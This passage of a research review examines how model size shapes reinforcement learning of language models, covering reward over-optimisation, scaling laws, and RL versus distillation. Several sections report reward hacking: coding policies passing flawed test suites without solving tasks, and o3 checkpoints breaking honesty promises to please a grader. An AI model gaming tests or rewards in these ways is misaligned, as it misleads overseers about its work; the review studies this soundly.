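In the experiments of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, small models over-optimised sooner. The main training method was Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, the original form of the Online DPO that Raychev and colleagues used. It learns from a fixed set of comparisons with no separate reward model, and the policy writes no answers of its own during training, so this is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense. But the mathematics still contains a reward. DPO amounts to fitting a reward model of the form

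$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

to the comparisons, where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its starting point. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the policy near its starting point, and has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in the 2022 formulas.

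Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants of it, each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and each model's win rate took the place of the gold reward.

Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the constraint was loose, the win rate peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones under the same settings, performed worst, and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less, and hardly at all with one of the variants.

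The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence, the shape Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the formula. The rise and fall in win rate is therefore better established here than the exact formula.

The smaller models also relied more on simple features. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well the length of an answer alone predicted its implicit reward, and length explained more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity learns the easiest pattern in the comparisons and extends it too far. Models of every size relied more on length when a tight constraint kept them close to their starting point, which fits the hypothesis if the constraint also limits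 what a model can learn.

DPO has another weakness, which does not depend on model size. Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, with A and B equally likely before training. The data contain two comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A. The loss depends only on the relative probability of A and B, and it is lowest when they remain equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the probability achieves this, but so does one that makes both equally unlikely and puts almost all the probability on C, which nobody has rated. Real comparisons cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so many very different policies can reach the same low loss.

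The size result is seriously confounded because in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so shrinking one shrinks the other. Given the 2022 results on reward-model size, the 1-billion-parameter model's small reward model would be enough to predict its early decline, so the decline doesn't show that small policies are more vulnerable. Gao and colleagues point out that Bai and colleagues, in a 2022 study of a general assistant, also enlarged the policy and the reward model together.

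The same difficulty affects a study of much smaller models. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) ran PPO on five models of 70 to 410 million parameters, training each one separately on simple stories, news and encyclopedia articles. They built each reward model from the policy's own starting checkpoint, and it learned to prefer intact text to text that they had cut short, shuffled or replaced with a passage from elsewhere. Of the 15 runs, three significantly raised the reward-model score and one significantly lowered it.

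Haque and colleagues conclude that fluency before reinforcement learning matters more than the number of parameters. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower for a model that predicts text better, and put the threshold at about 20. None of the seven runs that started above 20 gained more than a trivial amount, but three of the eight that started below it did not gain either, so a fluent start may be necessary but is not sufficient. The weakest of the three significant gains could be luck, since 15 tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive more often than not. All of these results, including the win rates, are based on reward-model scores, so they do not show whether the text got better.

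Their most useful finding may be about software. One common combination of training tools silently froze the parameters it was supposed to train, so PPO ran as usual but produced a gain of exactly zero. In models under 200 million parameters, low-precision arithmetic could also make the updates overflow in the first few steps. Either fault could be mistaken for evidence that very small models can't learn from reinforcement learning.

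### One weak grader and three sizes of policy

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it kept the grader fixed while training models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions. A weak grading model checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and a separate panel of graders supplied a reference score.

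All three policies reached similar rewards from the weak grader, and the larger ones scored higher with the panel. But the larger policies did not exploit the weak grader any less. As training continued, the weak grader gave credit for criteria it had not credited before, and the share of this new credit that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for every size.

The damage was modest at all three sizes, with the final checkpoint scoring between 0.45% and 1.81% lower than the best one in reference reward. The larger policies had shorter runs, ending at 450 steps for 14 billion parameters and 400 for 32 billion, so those two might have declined with more training. Within that limit, the results support the 2022 finding that policy size makes little difference to over-optimisation, and they extend it to policies about five times as large.

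### Policies that exploit more as they grow

Earlier experiments also gave evidence that greater capability worsens the effects of an imperfect reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained neural networks to control simulated traffic, epidemic restrictions, insulin doses and the plane in a video game. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these tasks and varied the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude. As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size.

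In one of the abrupt cases, the network controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true aim was short journeys, but the reward was average speed. Small networks let the cars merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway, which far outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, but the stopped cars made the average journey much longer. This change would have been hard to predict from the smaller networks' results.

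These were not language models, and their rewards were formulas rather than learned scores. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a similar pattern in language models that write code. Their proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test suite with known weaknesses. The gold reward was the share it passed in the complete suite. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy reward and less than 0.1 on the gold reward.

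In the most closely studied run, which trained a model with 14 billion parameters, the proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. This is over-optimisation in the sense of the 2022 paper, but here the proxy is a program and the gold standard is a better program. The fall is therefore easier to trust than one measured by a reward model that simulates a human judge.

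The first part of this fall came from overfitting to the incomplete test suite, before the policy learned to exploit the suite's weaknesses. The hacking rate did not reach 0.25 and stay there until about step 164. Before then, the policy wrote more and more programs that passed the incomplete suite without hacking but passed only some of the tests in the complete suite.

Beigi and colleagues also asked each trained model about a fixed set of hacking solutions, including whether each one was correct, whether limited tests would accept it, and by what mechanism. The last column below gives the share of these solutions for which the model clearly addressed all three points, as scored by two other models.

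| Policy size (parameters) | Final hacking rate | Clear answers to all three questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 7 billion | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 14 billion | 0.65 | 0.78 |

The two measures rise together, and both are low only in the smallest model. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ended with hacking rates between 0.45 and 0.50, so the result does not depend on one family's training data. Beigi and colleagues also list training a 32-billion-parameter model but report no result for it, so the trend covers only three sizes, the largest of which is 14 billion parameters.

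The difference between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models is less certain than the table suggests. The 7-billion model's score of 0.62 is the one the paper gives elsewhere for a base model, which has not been further trained to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.74. The 14-billion model was instruction-tuned, so the fair comparison on this measure may be between 0.74 and 0.78, a much smaller difference. Instruction tuning could also account for some of the difference in hacking rates.

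The larger step, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, is hard to interpret because every model had the same training budget. In the 14-billion-parameter run, most of the hacking appeared in the last sixty training steps, so a policy that learned only somewhat more slowly would have finished training before reaching that stage. The low hacking rate at 1.5 billion parameters may mean that a model of that size can't exploit the tests, or that it had not yet done so when training ended.

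### More training at a fixed size

The amount of training can change how a policy responds to its reward even when its size stays the same. In the video game that Pan and colleagues used, one reward gave too little weight to smooth flying. Larger networks did no worse under this reward, but with longer training, the true reward first rose along with the flawed one and then fell.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in a far more capable system, OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The study used checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of o3, without safety training, to test whether the model acts on what it believes the grader wants. A model that aims to please its grader behaves like one that aims to please its developers as long as the grader and developers want the same thing, so the experiments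 had to use cases where they want different things.

They did this by training two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then received a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

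An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also trended upward, while comparisons between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed relatively little.

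Højmark and colleagues did not compare model sizes, and their later checkpoints were also more capable, so their result does not separate the effect of practice from that of ability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result for two related models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek produced by reinforcement learning, had substantially higher hacking rates than DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks.

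This complicates any comparison between sizes. The coding experiment gave every policy the same number of steps, so a policy that learns slowly would stop at an earlier stage. The rubric experiment gave the larger policies fewer steps, which may make them look safer than they are.

### Errors that any policy can exploit and loopholes it must find

The 2022 comparison and the rubric experiment suggest that policy size has little effect on over-optimisation, while the coding experiment suggests a large effect. The kind of error in the reward may explain the difference, but none of these studies tested that interpretation.

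A learned score usually contains errors that affect all answers to some degree. If a reward model overrates long answers, for example, the longer answers in every batch will score higher for their length. Training can reinforce this error from the first step, and a policy of any size can write a longer answer. By contrast, a loophole in a set of tests has no effect on the reward until the policy happens to write an answer that uses it, so training can't reinforce its use before then.

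If the chance of using the loophole is $p$ for each answer, the chance that it turns up at least once in $m$ answers is

$$1 - (1 - p)^m.$$

Suppose a run samples 500 answers in each of 200 steps, or 100,000 in total. If $p$ is one in a million, the loophole has about a 10% chance of appearing during the run. If $p$ is one in 10,000, it will almost certainly appear, and will do so about ten times on average. These values are invented, but a hundredfold difference in $p$ between a small and a large model is plausible when the exploit requires code that the small model rarely gets right. Exploitation would then seem to start at a threshold model size, even if ability increased smoothly with size.

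One result from the coding experiment fits this account well. Beigi and colleagues took the 14-billion-parameter policy after it had begun to hack and switched it to the gold reward. The hacking rate fell from 0.40 to 0.03. When they restored the flawed tests 80 steps later, the rate reached 0.25 within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Most of the original delay was therefore the time the policy took to go from almost no hacks to a few, after which training quickly made them more common.

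By contrast, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes a flaw that any policy would find. The researchers raised the reward by half a standard deviation whenever an answer contained the word "absolutely". Among models of 8 billion parameters, the more able ones, which reasoned in writing before they answered, exploited this sooner than those that did not, but both kinds ended close to the maximum. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another easily exploited reward, which checked only the format of answers to questions about charts. The model's reward rose 4.7-fold, while its accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

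The nine flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues tested give partial support. Four measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and the true reward fell with network size in only one of these. The other five measured the wrong thing, or measured it in too narrow an area, and the true reward fell with size in four. Larger networks did the most harm where they could find a qualitatively different strategy. But the true reward also fell abruptly in the one exception among the wrongly weighted rewards, which penalised lane changes too lightly, so a reward with no obvious loophole can apparently still have a threshold.

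*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues more broadly that as policies become more capable, they move from exploiting surface features such as length to manipulating the grader, and eventually to tampering with the tests. The survey classifies findings from many different systems rather than measuring reward hacking across model sizes. Its argument is compatible with the result of Rafailov and colleagues, whose smallest models relied most on length. A small model may over-optimise by exploiting a reward's crude errors and a large one by exploiting its loopholes, so a single reward could fail for both.

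The coding experiment could test this directly if researchers showed the 1.5-billion-parameter policy a few examples of the exploit before training it on the flawed tests. If it then hacked about as often as the 14-billion-parameter policy, the obstacle was finding the loophole. If it still rarely hacked after a much longer run, it probably lacks the ability to use the loophole.

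## Experiments across model sizes when answers can be checked

Grading each answer with a program that compares it to a known solution avoids most of the errors that come from learned reward models and incomplete tests. Differences between model sizes are therefore better evidence about learning itself.

Tan and colleagues ran the widest comparison of this kind. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They trained both base and instruction-tuned versions, repeated each configuration three times, and tested the models on 500 problems held out from the same collection. The models all share one architecture, and they were trained with the same settings, including a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer.

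### How the learning rate grows with size

In the straight-line law that Tan and colleagues fitted to errors and compute, the slope depends on the size of the policy, $N$:

$$k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

The slope $k$ measures learning efficiency, in that ten times the compute multiplies the errors by $10^{-k}$. $K_{\max}$ is the slope that an extremely large policy would approach, and $N_0$ is the size at which a policy has half that slope. Doubling a policy's size nearly doubles the slope if the policy is much smaller than $N_0$, but barely changes it if the policy is much larger.

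Fits to the early part of the base models' runs gave $K_{\max} = 0.135$ and $N_0 = 13.1$ billion. The slopes in the table follow from these two constants. The last column estimates the total improvement that training could bring, using a different formula that Tan and colleagues fitted to the first 30% of each run.

| Base model (parameters) | Problems solved after training | Slope $k$ | Errors removed by ten times the compute | Estimated total gain (points) |
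|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 7.0% | 0.005 | 1% | – |
| 1.5 billion | 11.6% | 0.014 | 3% | – |
| 3 billion | 18.2% | 0.025 | 6% | 7 |
| 7 billion | 33.8% | 0.047 | 10% | 19 |
| 14 billion | 45.0% | 0.070 | 15% | 25 |
| 32 billion | 54.0% | 0.096 | 20% | 33 |
| 72 billion | 60.7% | 0.114 | 23% | 31 |

The slope rises by 37% between 14 and 32 billion parameters but by only 19% between 32 and 72 billion, although both steps multiply the model's size by about 2.3. Tan and colleagues conclude that efficiency gains diminish beyond 32 billion parameters. They tested only one size above that, and the formula has this flattening built in, so the trend could look different with larger models.

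The individual constants are also less certain than the slopes. For the instruction-tuned models, one fit gave $K_{\max} = 0.128$ and $N_0 = 17.3$ billion, while another, which used only the models up to 32 billion parameters, gave 0.144 and 28.3 billion. Both pairs give a slope of 0.103 for the 72-billion-parameter model. The formula therefore predicted the largest model's slope well from the smaller models, even though the second estimate of $N_0$ is more than 60% higher than the first.

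Ten times the compute improves the 0.5-billion-parameter model by about one percentage point, or five of the 500 test problems. This is close to the noise, since its repeated runs had an average standard deviation of 0.8 points. There is good evidence that this model learns slowly, but its exact slope depends heavily on the formula used.

Problem difficulty may explain some of the slow learning. Under GRPO, a question contributes nothing to the reward-driven update when every sampled answer is wrong, and this must have happened often to a model that still failed 93% of the test problems after training. Models of every size trained on the same problems, which Tan and colleagues had ordered by how often a 7-billion-parameter model solved them, so the experiment can't show whether an easier set would have helped the smallest models.

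Efficiency also depends on whether the comparison holds the number of training problems or the compute equal. Larger models always did better with the same number of problems, but with the same compute, the 32-billion-parameter model led at first and the 72-billion one overtook it later. Tan and colleagues estimated compute as six operations per parameter per token, so the smaller model used less than half as much compute on each token and could take more training steps.

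### Learning more efficiently but gaining fewer points

A larger model can learn more efficiently and still gain fewer points. Suppose a small model gets 80% of the test problems wrong and has a slope of 0.10, while a large one gets 40% wrong and has a slope of 0.15. (These slopes are illustrative and steeper than the fitted ones.) With ten times the compute,

$$0.80 \times 10^{-0.10} \approx 0.64, \qquad 0.40 \times 10^{-0.15} \approx 0.28.$$

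The small model gains 16 points and the large one gains 12. The small model's correct answers also increase by about 80%, compared with about 20% for the large one. But the large model's errors fall by 29%, and the small model's by only 21%. Whether small models gain less from reinforcement learning therefore depends on whether gains are measured in points, correct answers or errors.

In the runs by Tan and colleagues, larger models did better on both measures over most of the range. The estimated total gain grew from 7 points at 3 billion parameters to 33 points at 32 billion, then fell slightly to 31 at 72 billion. But Hou and colleagues found that larger policies gained less under a learned reward. The different rewards may explain this, but the studies also used different models and tests. The largest gains in points may well come at intermediate ability, because a model that starts near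 zero gets few correct answers to learn from, and one that starts near a perfect score has few errors left to remove.

The estimated gains come from a formula that describes the same runs with a lower limit on the errors. In slightly simplified notation, the share of test problems that a model gets wrong after training on $D$ problems is

$$L = F + \frac{\lambda}{1 + (D/D_0)^\beta}.$$

$F$ is the share of problems the model would still get wrong after unlimited training, $\lambda$ is the share that training can fix, $D_0$ is the number of problems at which half of $\lambda$ is gone, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the curve falls. At $D = D_0$, the error is $F + \lambda/2$, and it falls at a rate of $\lambda\beta/4$ per unit of $\ln D$. Dividing the rate by the error gives the slope on a plot with logarithmic axes:

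$$k = \frac{\lambda\beta/4}{F + \lambda/2} = \frac{\beta/2}{1 + 2F/\lambda}.$$

A model can have a shallow slope because its $\beta$ is small or because training cannot fix most of its errors. If two models have $\beta = 1$ and the same $D_0$, one with $F = 0.80$ and $\lambda = 0.07$ has a slope of 0.02, while one with $F = 0.40$ and $\lambda = 0.33$ has a slope of 0.15. The second slope is about seven times as steep, yet both models complete half of their improvement after the same number of problems.

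The fitted values of $D_0$ were similar across sizes, ranging from about 3,600 to 5,900 problems for models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, with no clear trend. This suggests that the small models in the experiment had lower limits but were not especially slow to reach them. However, Tan and colleagues put the formula in an appendix and describe several of its parts as underdetermined. They also fitted it to less than a third of each run, which makes the final level hard to estimate.

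The straight-line law has no such limit, but it predicts progress so slow that no one could afford the training run needed to distinguish it from a ceiling. Based on the slopes in the table, halving the errors would take about 430 times the compute for the 72-billion-parameter model and about 2.5 million times for the 7-billion-parameter model.

### Model size or better preparation

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on four models from another family, Llama 3, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The same formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the results, but with a much lower limit on the slope, $K_{\max} = 0.089$. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a fitted slope of 0.077 and solved about 50% of the held-out problems at its best. The instruction-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had a slope of 0.083 and solved 59%, so a model's size alone evidently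 doesn't determine how well it learns.

A likely reason is pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to vary pretraining separately from model size. They pretrained small models on human games, taught them to write out candidate lines of play, and then trained them with GRPO on puzzles with known solutions. They ran this reinforcement learning on models of four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, starting from several points in pretraining for each size.

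The models' puzzle scores rose faster with compute after more pretraining. Among models pretrained on the same number of tokens, the larger ones improved only slightly faster. Ranking the models by their prediction error at the end of pretraining almost perfectly matched their ranking by score after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. Only the 20-million-parameter runs lasted long enough to give a usable estimate of the ceiling on scores. The ceiling differed among these models even though they were the same size, and it could also be predicted from their prediction error.

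Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model that they trained on mathematics. Versions with more pretraining, from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after it. All versions were the same size, so only pretraining could account for the difference.

These models are far smaller than most of those in the Qwen experiment, so the relative importance of size and pretraining may differ for the Qwen models. But larger models in a family usually also predict text better, and the comparison by Tan and colleagues cannot separate this advantage from the effect of having more parameters. Some of the limits that seem to come from small size may therefore come from weaker pretraining.

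In the chess runs, the ranking of model sizes also depends on the measure. Shen and colleagues counted how many puzzles a model solved at least once in 16 attempts. On this measure, the 20-million-parameter model improved sharply at the start of reinforcement learning, while the larger models barely improved or got slightly worse.

### The ceilings of two models

Khatri and colleagues designed their S-shaped curve to estimate ceilings, and they ran training long enough to see the curve flatten. Their main model has 8 billion parameters. The larger one, Llama 4 Scout, is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 16 subnetworks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token, so about 17 billion parameters are active at a time. They trained both models on mathematics problems.

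The midpoint in the table is the amount of compute at which training reaches half of its eventual gain. The pass rates are for 1,000 problems held out from the training collection.

| Run | Ceiling $A$ | Steepness $B$ | Midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, standard settings | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 8 billion, longer answers allowed | 64.5% | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| 8 billion, larger batch | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 |
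| Scout | 71.0% | 1.65 | 4,242 |

The 8-billion-parameter model with the larger batch trained for 100,000 GPU-hours and Scout for 50,000. Scout overtook the smaller model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. Scout's ceiling was 6.5 points above the smaller model's highest ceiling. Three repeats of the standard run suggested that ceilings have a margin of error of about 2 points, so the difference is probably real.

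The comparison is still weak evidence about size, because it involves only two models, which also differ in architecture and pretraining. The training settings also moved the smaller model's ceiling by 3.5 points, more than half of the remaining distance to Scout. The runs with longer answers and larger batches improved more slowly at first, so a short experiment would have made the standard settings look better. Tan and colleagues limited every model to 4,096 tokens per answer, while the standard limit in these runs was about 14,000. Their models might have had higher ceilings if they had been allowed longer answers.

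The table also shows no simple relationship between model size and speed. Scout reached its midpoint much sooner than the 8-billion-parameter model did with a larger batch, but later than that model did with standard settings. Each model's midpoint also corresponds to a different gain, so a model that reaches its midpoint sooner does not necessarily have a higher score.

Scout was more stable than the 8-billion-parameter model. Training on the smaller model tended to break down when 10% to 15% of its answers ran past the length limit and were cut off. The final recipe kept this share below 5% for most of training in the smaller model and below 1% in Scout. Khatri and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at controlling the length of their reasoning and at following an instruction to stop. If so, a small model may need more careful engineering to reach its ceiling, and a run that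 collapses before then could make the ceiling look lower than it is.

### Straight lines and S-curves beyond the data

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve for the 8-billion-parameter model to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted performance over the next 50,000. For Scout, they used 16,000 GPU-hours to predict performance up to 45,000. The later results closely followed both predictions.

With the constants in the table, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run was therefore an easy test for the S-curve, which was already nearly flat. It was a harder test for a power law, in which the distance from the ceiling shrinks by a constant proportion each time compute doubles. A power law fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 100%, and one fitted from 5,000 to 50,000 gave 74%. The S-curve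 gave 64.5% for both ranges, and the model levelled off near 65%.

Shorter runs leave more room for disagreement. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a straight line on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}}\,\ln(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

$R$ is the score after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the score before training, $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the compute at which the line passes through $R_0$, and $B_{\text{lin}}$ is the slope. Both this paper and Tan and colleagues describe their laws as log-linear, but the laws differ. Here, the score rises by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in compute, while in Tan and colleagues' law the error rate falls by the same proportion. Suppose a model goes from 60% to 72% with ten times the compute. Under the law here, the next two tenfold increases would take it to 84%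 and 96%, and a third would take it past 100%. Under Tan and colleagues' law, the same two increases would take it to about 80% and 86%, and it would never reach 100%.

Cheng and colleagues trained the model once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted the straight line and the S-curve to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run levelled off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated it. The S-curve predicted the mixed run better on the average score and on most of the individual benchmarks. Which curve fit better therefore depended on the training data, even with the same model and algorithm. Predictions were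 reliable for mathematics and for the average of five benchmarks, but less so for programming and planning.

The two curves look alike over a short range because an S-curve is nearly straight in the middle. If $q$ is the fraction of the eventual gain that the model has made, the slope of the S-curve against $\ln C$ is

$$(A - R_0)\,B\,q(1-q).$$

The product $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 at the midpoint and 0.21 when $q$ is 0.3 or 0.7, so the slope between those points stays within 16% of its maximum. With $B = 1.7$, this stretch covers a 2.7-fold range of compute, and a run confined to it would give almost no information about the ceiling. Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to most of their chess runs for this reason.

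The results from Cheng and colleagues show that a ceiling fitted this way may mean little. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the S-curve for the mixed run had a ceiling of 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps, even though the model and its scores were the same. For the mathematics run, the fitted ceiling on this benchmark was 100%, with a midpoint at more than a million GPU-hours. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating these fitted values as long-run ceilings.

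The choice of score can affect a forecast as much as the choice of curve. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied agents that play video games. They could extrapolate an Elo rating to as much as 100 times the compute, but could not extrapolate the average game score well. Together, these results support forecasts over a few times the compute on the type of problem used in training, but not yet a formula that gives a small language model's ceiling from its size.

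### The same check for training and testing

These experiments use the same kind of check for the training reward and the test score, unlike the experiments with reward models. The researchers treat a correct final answer as the true goal, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning would look like progress in both training and testing.

Test scores can still fall in this design. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training data constant and varied how often each problem appeared. Up to 25 repetitions did no significant harm, but at 100 the policy overfitted to the training problems and did worse on new ones. The cause differs from that of over-optimisation because the reward for each problem is still correct, although the two could look alike on a graph, with the training reward rising as the test score falls. The remedy would be more varied problems rather than a larger reward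 model.

A model can improve on held-out problems without improving much on other tasks. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, training raised scores on other mathematics tests, from school word problems to the AIME, but barely changed scores on programming and science tests. Some larger models, especially those with 14 billion parameters, got worse at logic puzzles. In some runs by Khatri and colleagues with small batches, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising. A small model could therefore have a high ceiling on the kind of problem it trains on and still gain little elsewhere.

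These experiments support the idea that small models often improve less per unit of compute, at least on hard mathematics, and may plateau at lower performance. None tested whether distillation would be a better use of that compute. They also have no separate gold reward to measure over-optimisation. The 2022 scaling laws concern an imperfect proxy, so they can't explain why a small model plateaus when a program checks its answers.

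## Small models trained by reinforcement learning compared with small models taught by larger ones

The claim that small models gain little from reinforcement learning comes mainly from *DeepSeek-R1*, which DeepSeek-AI released in January 2025 and published in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek-AI trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model in two ways, and the version distilled from R1 did much better than the version trained by reinforcement learning alone.

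### One base model trained in two ways

The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), compares two models that both began as Qwen2.5-32B. One had more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science questions, and at each step it generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The other had no reinforcement learning and learned to imitate 800,000 answers generated with R1, seeing each two or three times. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

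| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning alone | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The model trained by reinforcement learning had to generate more than five million answers and train on them. The model taught by a larger one trained on 1.6 to 2.4 million existing answers, counting repeats. DeepSeek-AI concluded that smaller models relying on large-scale reinforcement learning "require enormous computational power and may not even achieve the performance of distillation". It also concluded that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

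Distillation therefore produced a better student with less training of the student. But the model trained by reinforcement learning evidently improved a lot too, since it roughly matched QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size from the Qwen team that scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 and 90.6% on MATH-500. The comparison does not include the base model's scores, so the size of the gain is unknown.

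DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter base model scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 after training with nearly the same recipe for about as many steps, 31 points higher than the 32-billion-parameter model. This is better evidence of a size limit, but the two base models had different pretraining, and the larger one could write longer answers late in its run.

Later summaries made the result sound more general. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) says distilled small models are better than small models given the same reinforcement learning, and an August 2026 review, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, repeats the claim for the distilled models as a group. DeepSeek-AI released six distilled models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, but only the 32-billion-parameter model has a counterpart trained from the same base by reinforcement learning.

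### The smaller models that DeepSeek-AI tried

DeepSeek-AI had started with smaller base models, one with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Reinforcement learning consistently failed to improve their AIME scores meaningfully. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and could not use the extra reasoning. Only models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially, and DeepSeek-AI advised other researchers to use sufficiently large models when testing reinforcement learning from scratch.

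This supports a size threshold more directly than the 32-billion comparison does, but DeepSeek-AI gave no scores for the failed trials. The supplement also contains a counterexample, Qwen2-Math-7B, which scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025 after about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates. The instruction-tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. DeepSeek-AI chose this model because it was released in August 2024, before the first reasoning models, and so could not have learned their style of reasoning from its training text.

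These results are consistent if the outcome depends on more than the number of parameters. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-Math model may have succeeded because it specialises in mathematics. Shen and colleagues found that better pretraining made reinforcement learning more effective in their chess and mathematics experiments. However, a newer mathematics model of the same size reached 55.5% on AIME 2024 through distillation.

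### When every answer is wrong

A small model rarely answers hard questions correctly, so its groups of answers are often all wrong and give GRPO no signal. With eight answers per question, a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 7.7% chance of getting at least one right, compared with 83.2% for a model that succeeds on 20%. A single correct answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.73 for each of two correct answers, but this makes up for little of the difference. In distillation, the teacher supplies the correct answer, so the student can learn from the question every time.

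In *DeepSeek-R1*-style training, each batch mixes easy and hard questions. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, argue that the easy questions determine the update, and that this can make correct answers to the hard ones even rarer, especially in a model with little capacity. They tested this on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters by sampling 256 answers to each question before and after reinforcement learning.

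The model's success rate rose by 36.6 percentage points on training questions it had solved in 65 to 128 of 256 attempts, and by 0.6 points on those it had solved one to four times. Eighteen test questions fell into this harder group for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and after training it failed all 256 attempts on three of them.

Reinforcement learning nevertheless raised this model's accuracy on the test from 61% to 74%. The share of questions the model solved at least once in 256 attempts barely changed, from 97.2% to 97.0%. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning improves accuracy without extending the range of questions a model can solve. But the share solved at least once could have risen by less than three points, so the results for individual hard questions are better evidence.

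### What the teacher adds

Kim and colleagues also compared two distilled versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek-AI trained the first on its 800,000 answers from R1. Kim and colleagues trained the second on correct answers from QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using only questions that the original model could already solve at least once in 256 attempts. The second model could therefore learn a new way of reasoning, but they assumed it would learn little new mathematics.

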